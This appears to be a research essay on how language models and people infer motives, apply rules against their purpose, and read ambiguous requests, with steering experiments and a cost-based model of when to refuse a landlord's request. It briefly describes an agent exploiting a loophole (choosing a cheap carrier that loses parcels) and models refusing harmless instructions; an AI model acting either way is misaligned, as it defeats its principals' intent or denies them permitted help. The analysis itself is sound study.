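People named a hostile motive in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, and Gemma did so in at most 1%. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, Gemma named a hostile motive in 55% to 93% of its answers. With a sentence of similar length about Stephan moving an armchair, it did so in 0% to 7%. Gemma can readily attribute malice, but it seems to do so only when given a reason. For the landlord's message, a comparable reason might be an old quarrel with the tenant. Whether mentioning one would change the intent the model infers or make it refuse is a separate question.

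The table gives less support to the idea that Gemma exaggerates virtue. Gemma named duty about half as often as people did when Stephan told compliance or the regulator, and it named concern more often than people did only when he told compliance. Its answers may have named fewer motives partly because Wu and Shi kept only the first sentence of each completion. When Stephan told the regulator, people's answers contained an average of 1.6 of the four motives, compared with 0.6 for Gemma's. Shorter answers would also contain fewer hostile motives, but that probably doesn't fully explain why Gemma named almost none.

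### Steering the ratings

Wu and Shi next steered Gemma at the answer position while it rated Dr Bauer. For each motive, they took the difference in average activations between texts stating the motive and texts stating its opposite, and added α times that difference. Without steering, Gemma's ratings, averaged over the four versions, were 0.89 points below people's for self-interest and 0.70 below for the wish to harm. Steering towards either motive smoothly raised the rating for that motive to the human average, at α = 0.92 for self-interest and α = 0.88 for the wish to harm.

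For the other two motives, they steered in the opposite direction. Concern fell to the human level at α = 0.27. Duty barely moved until α = 0.8 and then dropped steeply, matching people at α = 0.90 and ending 0.80 points below them at α = 1.

These directions therefore influence the ratings, but they aren't specific to one motive. Steering towards the wish to harm also brought the ratings of self-interest almost to the human level, and it raised the ratings of concern for others, which were already too high. Wu and Shi describe the shifts as acting on good or bad motives in general, but the rise in concern doesn't fit that description well. Steering may also have made Gemma more inclined to agree with any statement about motives. No single shift reproduced the whole human pattern.

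### Charity or moral evaluation

Wu and Shi suggest that Gemma may be "charitable by default". A generally charitable reader assumes people have good motives whatever they do. But reporting fraud is a good act, so we would expect similar ratings from a reader with evaluative consistency, a tendency to attribute good motives to good acts and bad motives to bad ones.

The case of the physician who keeps quiet helps to separate these possibilities. Gemma rated this physician lower than people did on all four motives, including duty (by 0.37 points) and concern for others (by 0.85). In the free answers, more than half of the people thought that Stephan might have kept quiet out of concern for someone, presumably his colleagues in many cases. Gemma suggested this in only 13% of its answers and mentioned self-interest in every answer.

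The probe for duty supports the same conclusion. Compared with the probe's reading, Gemma's answers exaggerated duty when Dr Bauer did the better thing and reported the fraud, and understated it when Dr Bauer kept quiet (a rating of −0.28 compared with a reading of 0.10). Concern didn't follow this pattern, since Gemma rated it above the probe's reading in both cases.

Evaluative consistency doesn't explain everything either. It predicts that Gemma should attribute more self-interest and malice to the silent physician than people do, yet its ratings for both were lower. The other models differed from one another. These are the ratings of the silent physician from the larger human sample and the models that received the same version:

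| | Duty | Concern | Self-interest | Wish to harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 2.33 | 3.16 | 3.28 | 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.81 | 3.06 | 3.37 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4o | 2.31 | 2.15 | 2.90 | 1.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.01 | 2.70 | 4.84 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.78 | 3.16 | 2.43 | 1.60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.78 | 1.81 | 4.66 | 1.86 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b look much more like evaluators than charitable readers. They rated self-interest far higher than people did when Dr Bauer stayed silent, and lower than people did when he told the compliance department. Gemini's rating fell from 4.84 to 1.85 between those two versions, while people's fell from 3.28 to 2.56. Llama 3.1 8B interpreted even silence charitably. These five models rated all the motives and Dr Bauer's character in a single reply, which may have made their answers more consistent with one another. Gemma rated each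 statement in a separate prompt.

A high rating for self-interest also needn't involve moral judgment. Keeping quiet is an obvious way to avoid trouble, and a model could infer that motive without disapproving of it.

So "charitable" is a good description of how these models read people who report fraud, but not of how they read people in general. The clearest similarity among the models is that none saw noticeably more of a wish to harm than people did, whatever Dr Bauer had done. This doesn't show that the models are less accurate than people. Dr Bauer is fictional, so there is no true motive to compare with the ratings, and people may be too suspicious.

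### An experiment with wrongful acts

Keeping quiet is only mildly wrong, if it is wrong at all. A better test would include an act that is clearly wrong but leaves the motive open. For example, Dr Bauer could warn Dr Schmitt to destroy the billing records before an inspection. The motive could be loyalty, a share of the money or a wish to damage the hospital. In a neutral version, Dr Bauer could forward a routine billing form.

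People and models would rate the same twelve statements for each act. Researchers could then calculate

balance = (duty + concern) − (self-interest + wish to harm)

and compare the model's balance with people's.

| Explanation | Good act | Neutral act | Wrongful act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General charity | Model higher | Model higher | Model higher |
| Evaluative consistency | Model higher | About equal | Model lower |
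| Reluctance to infer malice without a reason | Slightly higher | Slightly higher | Slightly higher |

The separate ratings would show whether models interpret motives charitably in general or are only reluctant to infer malice, because only general charity should also raise the ratings for duty and concern. Reluctance alone can't explain the existing results, since the models attributed more concern to a physician who reported the fraud than people did.

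If a model gave the wrongdoer worse motives than people did, it might still be drawing a reasonable inference, because helping to destroy evidence is a sign of what a person is like. A second experiment could keep the person's knowledge and actions the same and vary only the outcome. In both versions, Dr Bauer would report Dr Schmitt because the same records look fraudulent. Dr Schmitt would later turn out to be guilty in one version, and in the other an innocent victim of a software error who had already lost a job. If a model attributed more malice to Dr Bauer when Dr Schmitt was innocent, the bad outcome would be affecting its reading of the motive.

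### Intentional harm without malice

Some fine-tuned models call harmful side effects intentional more readily than people do, which is compatible with seeing less malice. A reader can say that Knobe's chairman harmed the environment intentionally but acted out of self-interest and didn't want to harm anything. Many of Lau and Reisenzein's readers similarly called the harm intentional but denied that it was his intention.

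The questions also require different inferences. Stories about side effects state what the person knew and usually what they cared about, so the reader mainly has to decide whether "intentionally" applies. The story about Dr Bauer doesn't state the doctor's reason, so the reader has to infer it. A model could readily call known harms intentional and still need strong evidence before inferring that someone wished to cause harm.

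Evaluative consistency could contribute to both results, because the side effects were bad and reporting fraud is good. To check this, researchers would need to ask the same model both questions about the same harmful act, without stating the motive.

### Hostile attribution bias in people

Some people have roughly the opposite tendency to Gemma's and see hostility where there is little evidence of it, which psychologists call hostile attribution bias. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who is cut off in traffic, takes it as deliberate aggression and starts tailgating the other car.

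The questionnaire in their title measures the bias with fifteen unpleasant situations. Five are clearly intentional, five are accidental and five are ambiguous, such as walking past teenagers and hearing them laugh. For each situation, people explain why the others acted as they did, then rate how intentional the act was and how much they blame the person responsible. Researchers using it have found that people with schizophrenia and people with traumatic brain injuries interpret the situations as more hostile than usual.

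Hostile attributional bias is associated with aggression. In *Hostile attributional bias and aggressive behavior in global context*, Dodge, Malone and colleagues (2015) studied 1,299 children in nine countries. Those who attributed hostile intent more often had more lasting problems with aggression, even after the researchers accounted for earlier aggression. The association also appears in how people hear remarks. In *It's not just what you say, it's how you say it too*, van den Berg and Lansu (2020) played recorded comments to 881 adolescents and found that the more aggressive ones heard more hostility in ambiguous comments.

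Whether hostile interpretation bias causes aggression is less certain. *The Effects of Cognitive Bias Modification on Hostile Interpretation Bias* (AlMoghrabi, Verhoef and colleagues, 2024) reviewed attempts to train people out of hostile readings. The training significantly reduced aggression only in people's reports of their own behaviour, so they may have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

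We can't yet compare how suspicious Gemma and these people are, because the questionnaire asks people to imagine that something unpleasant has happened to them, while Gemma judged a colleague who had mostly done something good. Having models answer the questionnaire themselves would remove that difference. Lyu and colleagues used language models only to score people's answers. A generally charitable model should explain the teenagers' laughter innocently. A model that matches motives to how bad an act seems should attribute more hostile motives as the situations become more hurtful, even when the evidence about intent stays the same.

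## Whether morality changes how people and models read rules and remarks

To apply a rule or understand an ambiguous remark, people have to work out what someone's words require or convey. Both tasks therefore resemble interpreting a request more closely than judging a side effect or a motive does.

### The truck in the park

In 1958, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued over an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart thought the words settle the clear cases. A car is a vehicle, so people can tell that the rule bans it without thinking about morality. Fuller replied with the example of a working army truck that local patriots want to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is also a vehicle, but Fuller thought the rule plainly allowed it. The ban presumably exists to keep visitors safe, and a truck on a pedestal wouldn't endanger them.

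Courts face the same choice between wording and purpose. In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues describe the case of Roderick Jones, an Australian who wanted Irish citizenship, which required a year's "continuous residence" in Ireland. In 2019, the High Court ruled that even a day trip abroad would interrupt that residence. The Court of Appeal rejected this as too literal and allowed up to six weeks of travel.

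A reader who departs from a rule's wording might be following what the rule-maker wanted or what the reader thinks is right. Fuller didn't need to separate the two, because he took a rule's purpose to be a morally worthy goal. Both also tend to give the same answer when the rule is decent. If a restaurant bans dogs to keep out noisy pets, its owner probably wouldn't mind a blind customer's guide dog, and turning the customer away would also be unkind.

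### Good rules and evil ones

To separate the two, Flanagan and colleagues invented rules with evil purposes. They recruited 127 law students in Ireland, who each read four stories. The rules had the same wording for all students, but good purposes for some and evil purposes for others. In one story, a family adopts the rule "Do not touch anyone outside the home", either to avoid a dangerous virus or to safeguard its racial purity. In another, a king sets a speed limit either to make the roads safer or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. Someone then goes against the rule's wording, its purpose, both or neither. The students rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that this person had violated the rule.

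| What the person went against | Good purpose | Evil purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Only the purpose | 3.96 | 2.30 |
| Only the wording | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Both | 6.25 | 4.78 |

Defeating a rule's good purpose raised the rating by an average of 2.02 points (2.34 when the person kept to the wording and 1.70 when they didn't). Defeating an evil purpose raised it by an average of only 0.35, which wasn't statistically significant. Students counted a good purpose as part of what the rule demands and largely ignored an evil one, whereas they would have treated both alike if they were simply enforcing what the rule-maker wanted. They still took the wording of evil rules into account, since someone who went against only the wording got the same rating whether the rule was good or evil.

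Students who thought the person had done "a bad thing" also tended to say the person had broken the rule, and this disapproval statistically accounted for the difference between their judgments of good and evil purposes. But the researchers asked about disapproval last, so some students may have disapproved because they had already decided the person broke the rule.

How easily people can guess a purpose could also explain part of the result. In a later experiment by the same team, 404 people read about rules whose purposes were either easy or hard to guess from the wording. In one story, a headmaster bans phones from the classroom, either to make students pay attention or to reduce envy over accessories. Both versions stated the purpose, yet people gave more weight to purposes that were easy to guess. Few people would guess that a ban on touching outsiders is about racial purity, so the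 evil purposes may have counted for less partly because they were surprising. Flanagan and colleagues similarly suggest that readers may think rule-makers are more likely to have good aims. An experiment could test this by using good and evil purposes that are equally easy to guess.

### Blame that has nothing to do with the rule

Flanagan and colleagues then kept the rule and its purpose the same and varied only how badly the person behaved in other respects. In one of the stories they gave to 168 law students, a city bans dogs from restaurants because of unruly pets, and a blind person brings in a well-behaved guide dog. The owner either looks after the dog properly or carries it in an uncomfortable carrier after an operation. The rule has nothing to do with how owners treat their dogs. In stories like this one, where the person breaks only the wording of the rule, bad behaviour raised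 the average violation rating from 2.60 to 4.37. In stories where the person defeated only the purpose, it made no significant difference.

The students may have said "violated" just to express disapproval, as Adams and Steadman argued people do with "intentionally". To check, the researchers asked 213 other people separate questions about morality and rule-breaking, so that these participants could condemn the owner without calling the visit a violation. Bad behaviour still raised the violation ratings, but only from 4.06 to 4.74 in stories like the guide dog's. Because the two experiments used different participants and questions, we can't tell how much of the earlier effect came from students expressing disapproval.

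Time to think reduced the influence of anything besides the wording. A further 359 people answered yes or no, either within four seconds or after a delay of at least fifteen:

| What the person went against | Quick answer: violation | Delayed answer: violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the wording | 52% | 67% |
| Only the purpose | 43% | 26% |

Flanagan and colleagues conclude that people react morally first and follow the text more closely after reflecting. But the delayed group also saw the story again and had to explain their answers in writing, so the wording may just have been fresher in their minds.

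These experiments show that moral appraisal changes verdicts about whether someone broke a rule, but they don't establish that it changes what people think the words mean. Someone who says the caring owner didn't violate the dog ban may think the ban has an unwritten exception for guide dogs, or that it covers guide dogs but nobody should apply it to this one.

### What people think a rule is for

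People's answers look different when researchers ask directly about a rule's purpose. In one story from *Purposes in law and in life*, by de Almeida, Knobe and colleagues, Lord Bacon discovers wartime land mines on his estate and starts fining trespassers to protect the poor families who walk across it. Over the years he becomes prejudiced against the families and begins using the same rule to keep out everyone but nobles. In other stories, the rule's aim changes from bad to good.

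The researchers asked 145 Americans how much they agreed that each aim was the rule's purpose. Participants favoured the aim the rule-maker currently used the rule for, and whether that aim was good or bad made no detectable difference. They answered the same way about a scenario in which Lord Bacon built a wall instead of making a rule. About 150 Brazilian lawyers and law students, who judged only rules, also favoured the current aim, whether it was good or bad.

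The current use might have been such a strong clue that it hid a moral effect, so the researchers tried stories that didn't mention a current use. In one, all fifty members of a city council vote to clear houses from the hillsides. Thirty want to raise land values and twenty want to protect the people living there from landslides, or the other way round. Courts now need to know the law's purpose. Another 145 Americans agreed more strongly that the purpose was the majority's aim, and the morality of that aim again made no detectable difference. But when 101 Brazilian lawyers read these stories, they rated good purposes higher than bad ones. De Almeida and colleagues suspect that lawyers have a special notion of purpose that they use when a legal decision depends on it. The two groups came from different countries, so culture could also explain the difference.

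Together with the findings on evil rules, these results suggest that ordinary readers can recognise an evil purpose and then disregard it when they decide who broke the rule. Morality would then affect how they apply the rule but not what they think its author wanted. However, no one has shown this in the same people with the same stories. The stories also stated everyone's aims, so readers never had to infer an aim from ambiguous words, as an assistant must with the landlord's message about the tenant in 4B.

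### A ban that the treaty doesn't state

Pirker and Skoczeń (2022), in *Pragmatic Inferences and Moral Factors in Treaty Interpretation*, did ask what words convey. In their first experiment, 270 Americans read a treaty rule about which institutions a court can check. They then judged whether a lawyer's statement that the rule lets the court review a parliament's acts was true. Each of four groups read a different wording of the rule, ranging from the most explicit, which named the parliament, to the least explicit, which named only two other institutions.

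In the second experiment, 257 Americans read about a treaty in which countries agree that genocide is a crime. The lawyer said that the treaty obliges these countries not to commit genocide. In the most explicit version of the treaty, the countries agreed to "prevent, punish and never commit genocide". The third version left out "never commit", and the fourth mentioned only "a serious human rights violation".

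| Wording of the treaty | Court: lawyer's statement is true | Genocide: lawyer's statement is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States the conclusion outright | 93% | 97% |
| Leaves a small gap to fill in | 89% | 98% |
| Only implies the conclusion | 40% | 89% |
| Gives the least explicit support | 50% | 88% |

Agreement fell sharply as the wording became less explicit in the first experiment but barely changed in the second. Pirker and Skoczeń conclude that strong moral views can override people's usual sensitivity to wording. If so, morality changed how people interpreted the treaty, because they were judging what it conveys.

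The comparison is too loose to establish this. The topics differ, and most people know that genocide is illegal, so some may have judged the lawyer's statement by what they already knew. Pirker and Skoczeń accept that this is possible, but reply that people who knew about other bans had no need to find one in this treaty.

The inferences also differ in strength. A country that promises to prevent and punish genocide can hardly remain free to commit it, however strongly the reader feels about genocide. A rule that lists two institutions suggests, if anything, that the third is excluded. Researchers could test whether moral feeling affects the genocide inference by keeping the sentence and changing the offence to, say, the late filing of shipping records. If nine in ten people still inferred a duty to file on time, the high agreement about genocide wouldn't be evidence of a moral effect.

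### Swearing and insults

In "The waiter shattered the damn glass", the speaker could be annoyed with the glass, the waiter or the whole event. The linguists Lyn Frazier, Brian Dillon and Charles Clifton suggested that listeners take "damn" to target whoever seems to blame. They found that listeners chose the subject of the sentence as the target more often when it was a person than when it was a thing, but the sentences they compared also differed in other ways. A later experiment with 100 Americans varied only whether the waiter broke the glass on purpose or by accident. People chose the waiter as the target more often when the act was deliberate.

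Here blame did change the interpretation, but listeners may not have been relying on their own moral feelings. A speaker is probably angrier with someone who breaks a glass deliberately, and a listener who doesn't care about the glass can work that out. The speaker's likely moral attitude is evidence about what they mean, so using it is compatible with the claim that inferring intent is a factual task.

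*Ambiguity Under Scrutiny* (Korman, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found a different result for offensive remarks. It compared microaggressions, which are subtle and often ambiguous insults to members of minority groups, with faux pas, which cause offence because the speaker has made an incidental factual mistake. People didn't judge either kind of remark to be definitely intentional, yet they blamed the speakers of microaggressions more. In a second experiment, people judged microaggressions much the same whether or not the story said the speaker held prejudiced or ignorant beliefs. Korman and colleagues think people blamed these speakers for a lasting prejudice they suspected behind the mistaken belief.

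So the verdict on the speaker differed more clearly than the judgment of whether the speaker caused harm intentionally. Neither judgment measures what people thought the remark meant, since two listeners can agree on its meaning and still disagree about whether saying it revealed prejudice.

### How language models apply rules

Besides the chairman story, Almeida and colleagues gave four chatbots stories about rules. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) reports that the chatbots' verdicts on these correlated very highly with people's. But the rule stories were already online, so memorisation could explain the match.

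To rule this out, Nunes and colleagues wrote new stories after the models' training data ended. In an old story, a blind man called Derek takes his guide dog into a restaurant that bans dogs. In the matching new one, Louis, who has a disability, brings a well-behaved service dog. They gave 115 people either the old or the new stories, and did the same with 240 separate runs each of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B.

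Both wording and purpose affected every model's verdicts in the new stories as well as the old. People relied slightly less on wording in the new stories, where breaking a rule's wording raised their ratings by 2.78 points, compared with 3.08 in the old ones. The researchers hadn't expected this, but all four models shifted in the same direction, which would be unlikely if they were only repeating memorised answers.

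Four further experiments brought the total to 13 models and tested other influences, such as different instructions and rating scales. Telling a model to hurry doesn't reduce the computation available to it, and some models ignored the instruction. Smaller models were more likely to answer as hurried people do. Letting models reason for longer made no detectable difference to most of them, but it shifted the answers of GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 towards the rule's purpose. In the experiment by Flanagan and colleagues, people who had more time shifted towards the rule's wording instead.

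Nunes and colleagues varied whether someone defeated a rule's purpose, but they didn't separately vary whether that purpose was good or evil. A high correlation between models' and people's verdicts doesn't separate the influence of a rule's purpose from that of moral evaluation either. A model that lets Louis in may be following what the restaurant wanted or treating the exclusion of a disabled customer as wrong.

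Researchers could separate these by giving models the story of the family that bans touching outsiders to protect its racial purity. They would ask what the family wanted the rule to achieve, and whether someone who followed the wording but defeated that aim had broken the rule. If a model identified the racist aim but disregarded it when judging whether the rule was broken, its answers would resemble those of the people in the human experiments. If it gave the family a kinder aim than the story implies, morality would be affecting how it interpreted what the family wanted. The story would have to hint at the aim without stating it, because otherwise the model could copy the answer.

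### Loopholes

Someone who deliberately obeys the words of an instruction while defeating its purpose is exploiting a loophole. In the story about the classroom phone ban, Jill keeps to the wording by texting her friends from a brand new Apple Watch. People's verdicts on cases like hers depended on how obvious the rule's purpose was. The ratings below run from 1 (no violation) to 4 (violation):

| What the person went against | Obvious purpose | Obscure purpose |
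| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the wording | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Only the purpose | 2.8 | 2.6 |

Whether Jill knew the rule's purpose made no detectable difference. This is surprising, since only someone who knows the purpose can set out to get around it. People seem to have considered what she should have known rather than what she did know.

Models can recognise loopholes in other people's behaviour. Nunes and colleagues cite 2023 work by Murthy and colleagues in which models distinguished loopholes from outright violations about as well as people did. A model that can do this may still exploit loopholes itself. For example, an agent told to use the cheapest carrier could choose one that loses half the parcels.

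A loophole can also defeat a bad purpose. Suppose the landlord wants to harass the tenant, and an assistant replies with a polite offer to pay the tenant to leave. The offer fits the words "Help me get the tenant in 4B out" but frustrates the landlord's plan. The reply alone doesn't show whether the assistant misread the landlord or understood and chose a harmless way to comply. Most people might not mind such a reply, given how little weight the law students gave to evil purposes.

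### An author who can answer

Rules often outlast the people who wrote them, and they can have many authors. Pirker and Skoczeń point out that the speaker behind a treaty could be the countries, their representatives or their parliaments. A chatbot's user is usually one person who typed the request a moment ago, so it is much clearer what the author wanted. De Almeida and colleagues repeat an example by the legal scholars Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, in which a mother who confuses "ottoman" with "autobahn" leaves a note asking for the autobahn to go next to the sofa. Her family knows to move the ottoman, so they depart from her words entirely without making a moral judgment.

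The reader's role differs too. The law students were judging someone else's actions, and their disregard of an evil purpose had no effect on the rule-maker. An assistant is deciding how to act. If it leaves out part of what the user wants, the user gets something other than what they asked for and may not notice.

The results on rules should carry over best to standing instructions. The manager tells the agent once to use the cheapest carrier, and the agent may then apply that instruction hundreds of times, including to deliveries the manager never thought about and when nobody is there to ask. For those deliveries, the agent has to weigh the instruction's wording against its purpose, much as a judge does. But the experiments on people don't show whether a bad side effect would change what the agent thinks the manager meant, or only what it is willing to do.

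When the author is available, the simplest way to resolve an ambiguity is to ask. The manager can say whether the firm's environmental policy still applies and has little reason to lie about it, though the landlord may have a reason to lie. In an experiment with about 750 people, readers tended to accept a speaker's later explanation of what they had meant, even when the speaker had stood to gain from misleading the listener. In a companion experiment, the same kind of explanation didn't make people blame the speaker less. If the landlord answers that he only wants to make the tenant an offer, that settles which task he is now asking for, but not what he plans to do if the tenant refuses.

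## Four ways harm can affect the reading of a request

When an assistant can't ask what a request means, or can't trust the answer, it has to estimate how likely each reading is and then choose a reply. Bayes' rule covers the estimate. If r is a reading and w is the wording of the request, then

P(r | w) ∝ P(r) × P(w | r).

P(r) is how common reading r is among people who might send such a request, and P(w | r) is how likely someone who meant r is to word it this way. The symbol ∝ means the assistant multiplies these two probabilities for each reading, then scales the results to add up to 1.

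Choosing the reply is a separate step. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a rule for programs that sort cases into classes, which is to pick the class with the lowest expected cost. The same rule works for replies. If C(a, r) is the cost of giving reply a to someone who meant r, the best reply has the lowest value of

cost(a) = Σ P(r | w) × C(a, r), where the sum runs over the readings.

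Harm can be evidence about what the sender wants, and it can make a misreading more serious. It can also distort the model's estimate of how likely a reading is, or change what counts as intending something.

### Evidence

Suppose that 5 in every 100 landlords who write "Help me get the tenant in 4B out by the end of the month" want to harass the tenant, and the other 95 want a lawful agreement. One landlord adds "and nothing in writing", which harassers are six times as likely to add. The odds of harassment rise from 5:95 to 30:95, so the probability rises from 5% to 30/125, or 24%. (All the figures for the landlord are made up.)

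The assistant can reach 24% without disapproving of anything. If 5% of landlords wanted the tenant out temporarily for repairs, a phrase six times as common among them as among other landlords would also raise the probability of that reading from 5% to 24%. Harmful conduct may often be stronger evidence, though, because behaviour that follows norms reveals less about a person's state of mind, as Uttich and Lombrozo argue in *Reversing the side-effect effect*.

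The reasons people give are also evidence. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, states that even unverified reasons can change how likely a benign or malicious reading is, and that someone who gives a false reason takes on part of the responsibility for any harm. If the landlord writes that a lawyer has approved the plan, the assistant may therefore judge harassment less likely and its own mistake, if it makes one, less serious. A test that only added a reason to the request couldn't separate these effects.

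### Stakes

Without the extra phrase, the probability of harassment is 5% again. We assign a loss of 1 to refusing if the landlord wanted an agreement, and a loss of H to helping if the landlord wanted to harass the tenant. The right reply has a loss of 0 in either case.

If p is the probability of harassment, helping has an expected loss of pH and refusing has an expected loss of 1 − p. As in the carrier example, refusing is better when p is above a threshold, which here is 1/(1 + H). With H = 10, the threshold is 9.1%, so the assistant should help if p is 5%. Suppose the building's records show that the tenant has a heart condition, which makes harassment much more dangerous and raises H to 30. The threshold falls to 3.2%, so the assistant should refuse, although p is still 5%.

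Anthropic's document lists the probability of harm and its severity as separate considerations. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message, and says that some tasks are too dangerous to help with even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could misuse them. Under the formula above, those thresholds correspond to H = 999 and H = 999,999. Other tasks would be fine even if most users meant harm, which requires H to be below 1. When Claude declines a request that is almost always benign, the document suggests that it acknowledge that the user probably isn't malicious. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse some people whom it interprets charitably, but that doesn't establish how its models behave.

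Stakes also affect whether to ask a question. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, explain asking by expected regret, which is how much someone can expect to lose by acting now instead of with full information. For the landlord's request, this is the smaller of pH and 1 − p. It is 0.50 when H = 10 and 0.95 when H = 30. In their model, the chance of asking is

P(ask) = σ(τ × (regret − c)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

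τ measures how sharply asking responds to regret, and c can represent the burden of asking. With the paper's estimate of 3.6 for τ and a made-up value of 0.7 for c, raising H from 10 to 30 raises the chance of asking from 33% to 71%, even though the probability of harassment stays the same.

Their experiments suggest that people do respond to stakes. In one, 120 people imagined receiving instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and rated how likely they were to take various actions. They rated asking for clarification about 4 points higher out of 100 when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Uncertainty had a larger effect. The rating rose by about 20 points when there were two options instead of one, but no further when there were three. How often people ask is therefore a poor measure of their uncertainty, and it partly reflects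 how bad a mistake would be.

### Distortion

If the estimated probability of harassment changes when only the severity of the harm changes, severity has distorted the estimate. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) tested for this distortion in people in *Estimating the probability of negative events*. Participants saw a picture of an orchard in which coloured cells marked the trees with bad apples. Some read that the bad apples were deadly, and others that they only tasted sour. Everyone then estimated the chance that the farmer's daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose at random. Both groups saw the same pictures, but the group told that the apples were deadly gave higher estimates.

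In a later experiment, the apples were deadly for everyone. One group read that the farmer could do nothing more to protect his daughter. The other read that he wanted their estimate to help him decide whether to build an electric fence. The second group gave higher estimates. Harris and colleagues concluded that severity doesn't inflate estimates by itself. People seem to estimate high when someone could act on the number and an underestimate would be worse than an overestimate.

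If a model does the same, it may count the harm twice, once in the probability and again in H. Suppose H rises from 10 to 15, which lowers the refusal threshold to 6.3%. At the correct probability of 5%, the model should still help. If the added danger also raises its estimate of that probability to 12%, it will refuse.

This distinction matters for error management theory. *The subtleties of error management* criticises earlier accounts for not clearly defining "bias". If people only behave more cautiously, the theory reduces to a version of expected utility theory. In the landlord example, refusing at 5% because H is 30 is ordinary caution, whereas raising the estimate from 5% to 12% is a bias in judgment.

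One objection is that gravity may itself be evidence, since graver wrongs are often rarer. Perhaps one landlord in 10,000 wants to drive the tenant out by setting fire to the flat. A model should then give arson a far lower probability than harassment. Gravity could also affect the wording, because a landlord planning arson would have more reason to write an innocent-sounding message. If researchers compare a grave reading with a milder one, both P(r) and P(w | r) may therefore differ.

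Researchers can avoid this problem by changing a fact that the sender doesn't know. If the landlord has never seen the record of the tenant's heart condition, it can't have influenced what the landlord wanted or wrote. A model that gives harassment a higher probability after reading the record is therefore distorting its estimate. Researchers would need to state clearly that the landlord hasn't seen the record and check that the model takes this into account.

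### The concept of intending

Harm could also change how a model applies words like "intend" and "want". Suppose that, of the 95 landlords who want a lawful agreement, 10 don't care whether the tenant suffers. If only people who aim at suffering count as wanting it, 5% of all the landlords want the tenant to suffer. If indifference is enough when the effect is bad, as it might be on Pettit and Knobe's account, the figure is 15%. The same account wouldn't count indifferent landlords as wanting the tenant to find a better flat, because that effect is good.

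The higher figure doesn't involve any new prediction about the landlords. A draft offer to the tenant would still satisfy all 95. To detect this effect, researchers would have to ask both what the landlord intends and which reply would give him what he asked for.

### Why refusal rates can't separate these effects

All four effects can lead to the same reply. The table is based on the figures from the examples above and on the assumption that the assistant treats a person as a harasser whenever it describes them as wanting the tenant to suffer.

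| | Probability used for harassment | H | Expected cost of helping | Expected cost of refusing | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 5% | 10 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Help |
| Evidence: "nothing in writing" | 24% | 10 | 2.40 | 0.76 | Refuse |
| Stakes: heart condition | 5% | 30 | 1.50 | 0.95 | Refuse |
| Distortion: estimate inflated by gravity | 12% | 15 | 1.80 | 0.88 | Refuse |
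| Concept: indifference counts as wanting | 15% | 10 | 1.50 | 0.85 | Refuse |

Someone who saw only the replies couldn't tell these cases apart. So even if a model refuses more often when the possible harm is more serious, its refusal rate alone can't show that moral evaluation changed how it interpreted the requests.

Studies of models' activations also suggest that recognising harm and refusing are partly separate. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that a model may internally classify an instruction as harmless and still refuse it. The researchers identified one direction in the activations for harmfulness and another for refusal. They then gave models harmless instructions and asked whether each could cause harm, with "No" and "Certainly" as the possible answers. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while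 steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals. The second is weaker evidence that the model's judgment stayed the same, because the refusal direction seems mainly to promote refusal words, including "No". *SafeDepth* (2026) also found that a probe could detect harmful intent in a model's activations before later layers determined whether it would refuse.

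A model may also fail to help for reasons unrelated to harm. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four fairly small models. Of these, 40.0% were genuine refusals, while in 51.5% the model declined because of the language or didn't produce a usable answer. Refusals made up most of the non-harmful answers from larger models, but researchers still need to check why a model didn't help before counting its answer as a refusal.

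### Requests for a direct test

A direct test would compare requests that differ morally but not in the evidence about what the sender wants. Researchers could give one group of writers a harmful goal and another group an innocent one, then ask everyone to write a short message to an assistant. They would keep only the messages that both groups wrote about equally often, so that P(w | r) is roughly the same for both readings. They would also tell the model how many senders out of 100 had each goal. If 25 had the less common goal, the correct probability for that reading would be about 25%, whether or not it was harmful.

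For the landlord's message, the less common reading could take three forms:

- the landlord wants to harass the tenant
- the landlord wants the tenant out temporarily for repairs
- the landlord wants the tenant out because of a gas leak

The repairs and the gas leak are both innocent, but misunderstanding the request about repairs would do little damage, while misunderstanding the one about the gas leak could be deadly. If a model overestimates both harassment and the gas leak, it is probably reacting to danger. If it overestimates only harassment, a moral explanation is more likely. A separate comparison would use the harassment version with and without the heart condition that the landlord doesn't know about.

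Researchers should also vary how common each intention is. If only 5% of senders want to harass the tenant, a model asked for the most likely reading will almost always choose the lawful one, even if it considerably overestimates harassment. If the share is near 50%, a small error in its estimate could change its choice.

### Measuring the reading separately from the reply

The model would answer each question in a fresh conversation, so that one answer couldn't influence the next. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), models similarly predicted whether they would refuse a request and rated its harm from 1 to 5, then received the same request in a new conversation. But a harm rating can combine how likely harm is with how bad it would be, so a direct test should have the model estimate the probability of each reading instead.

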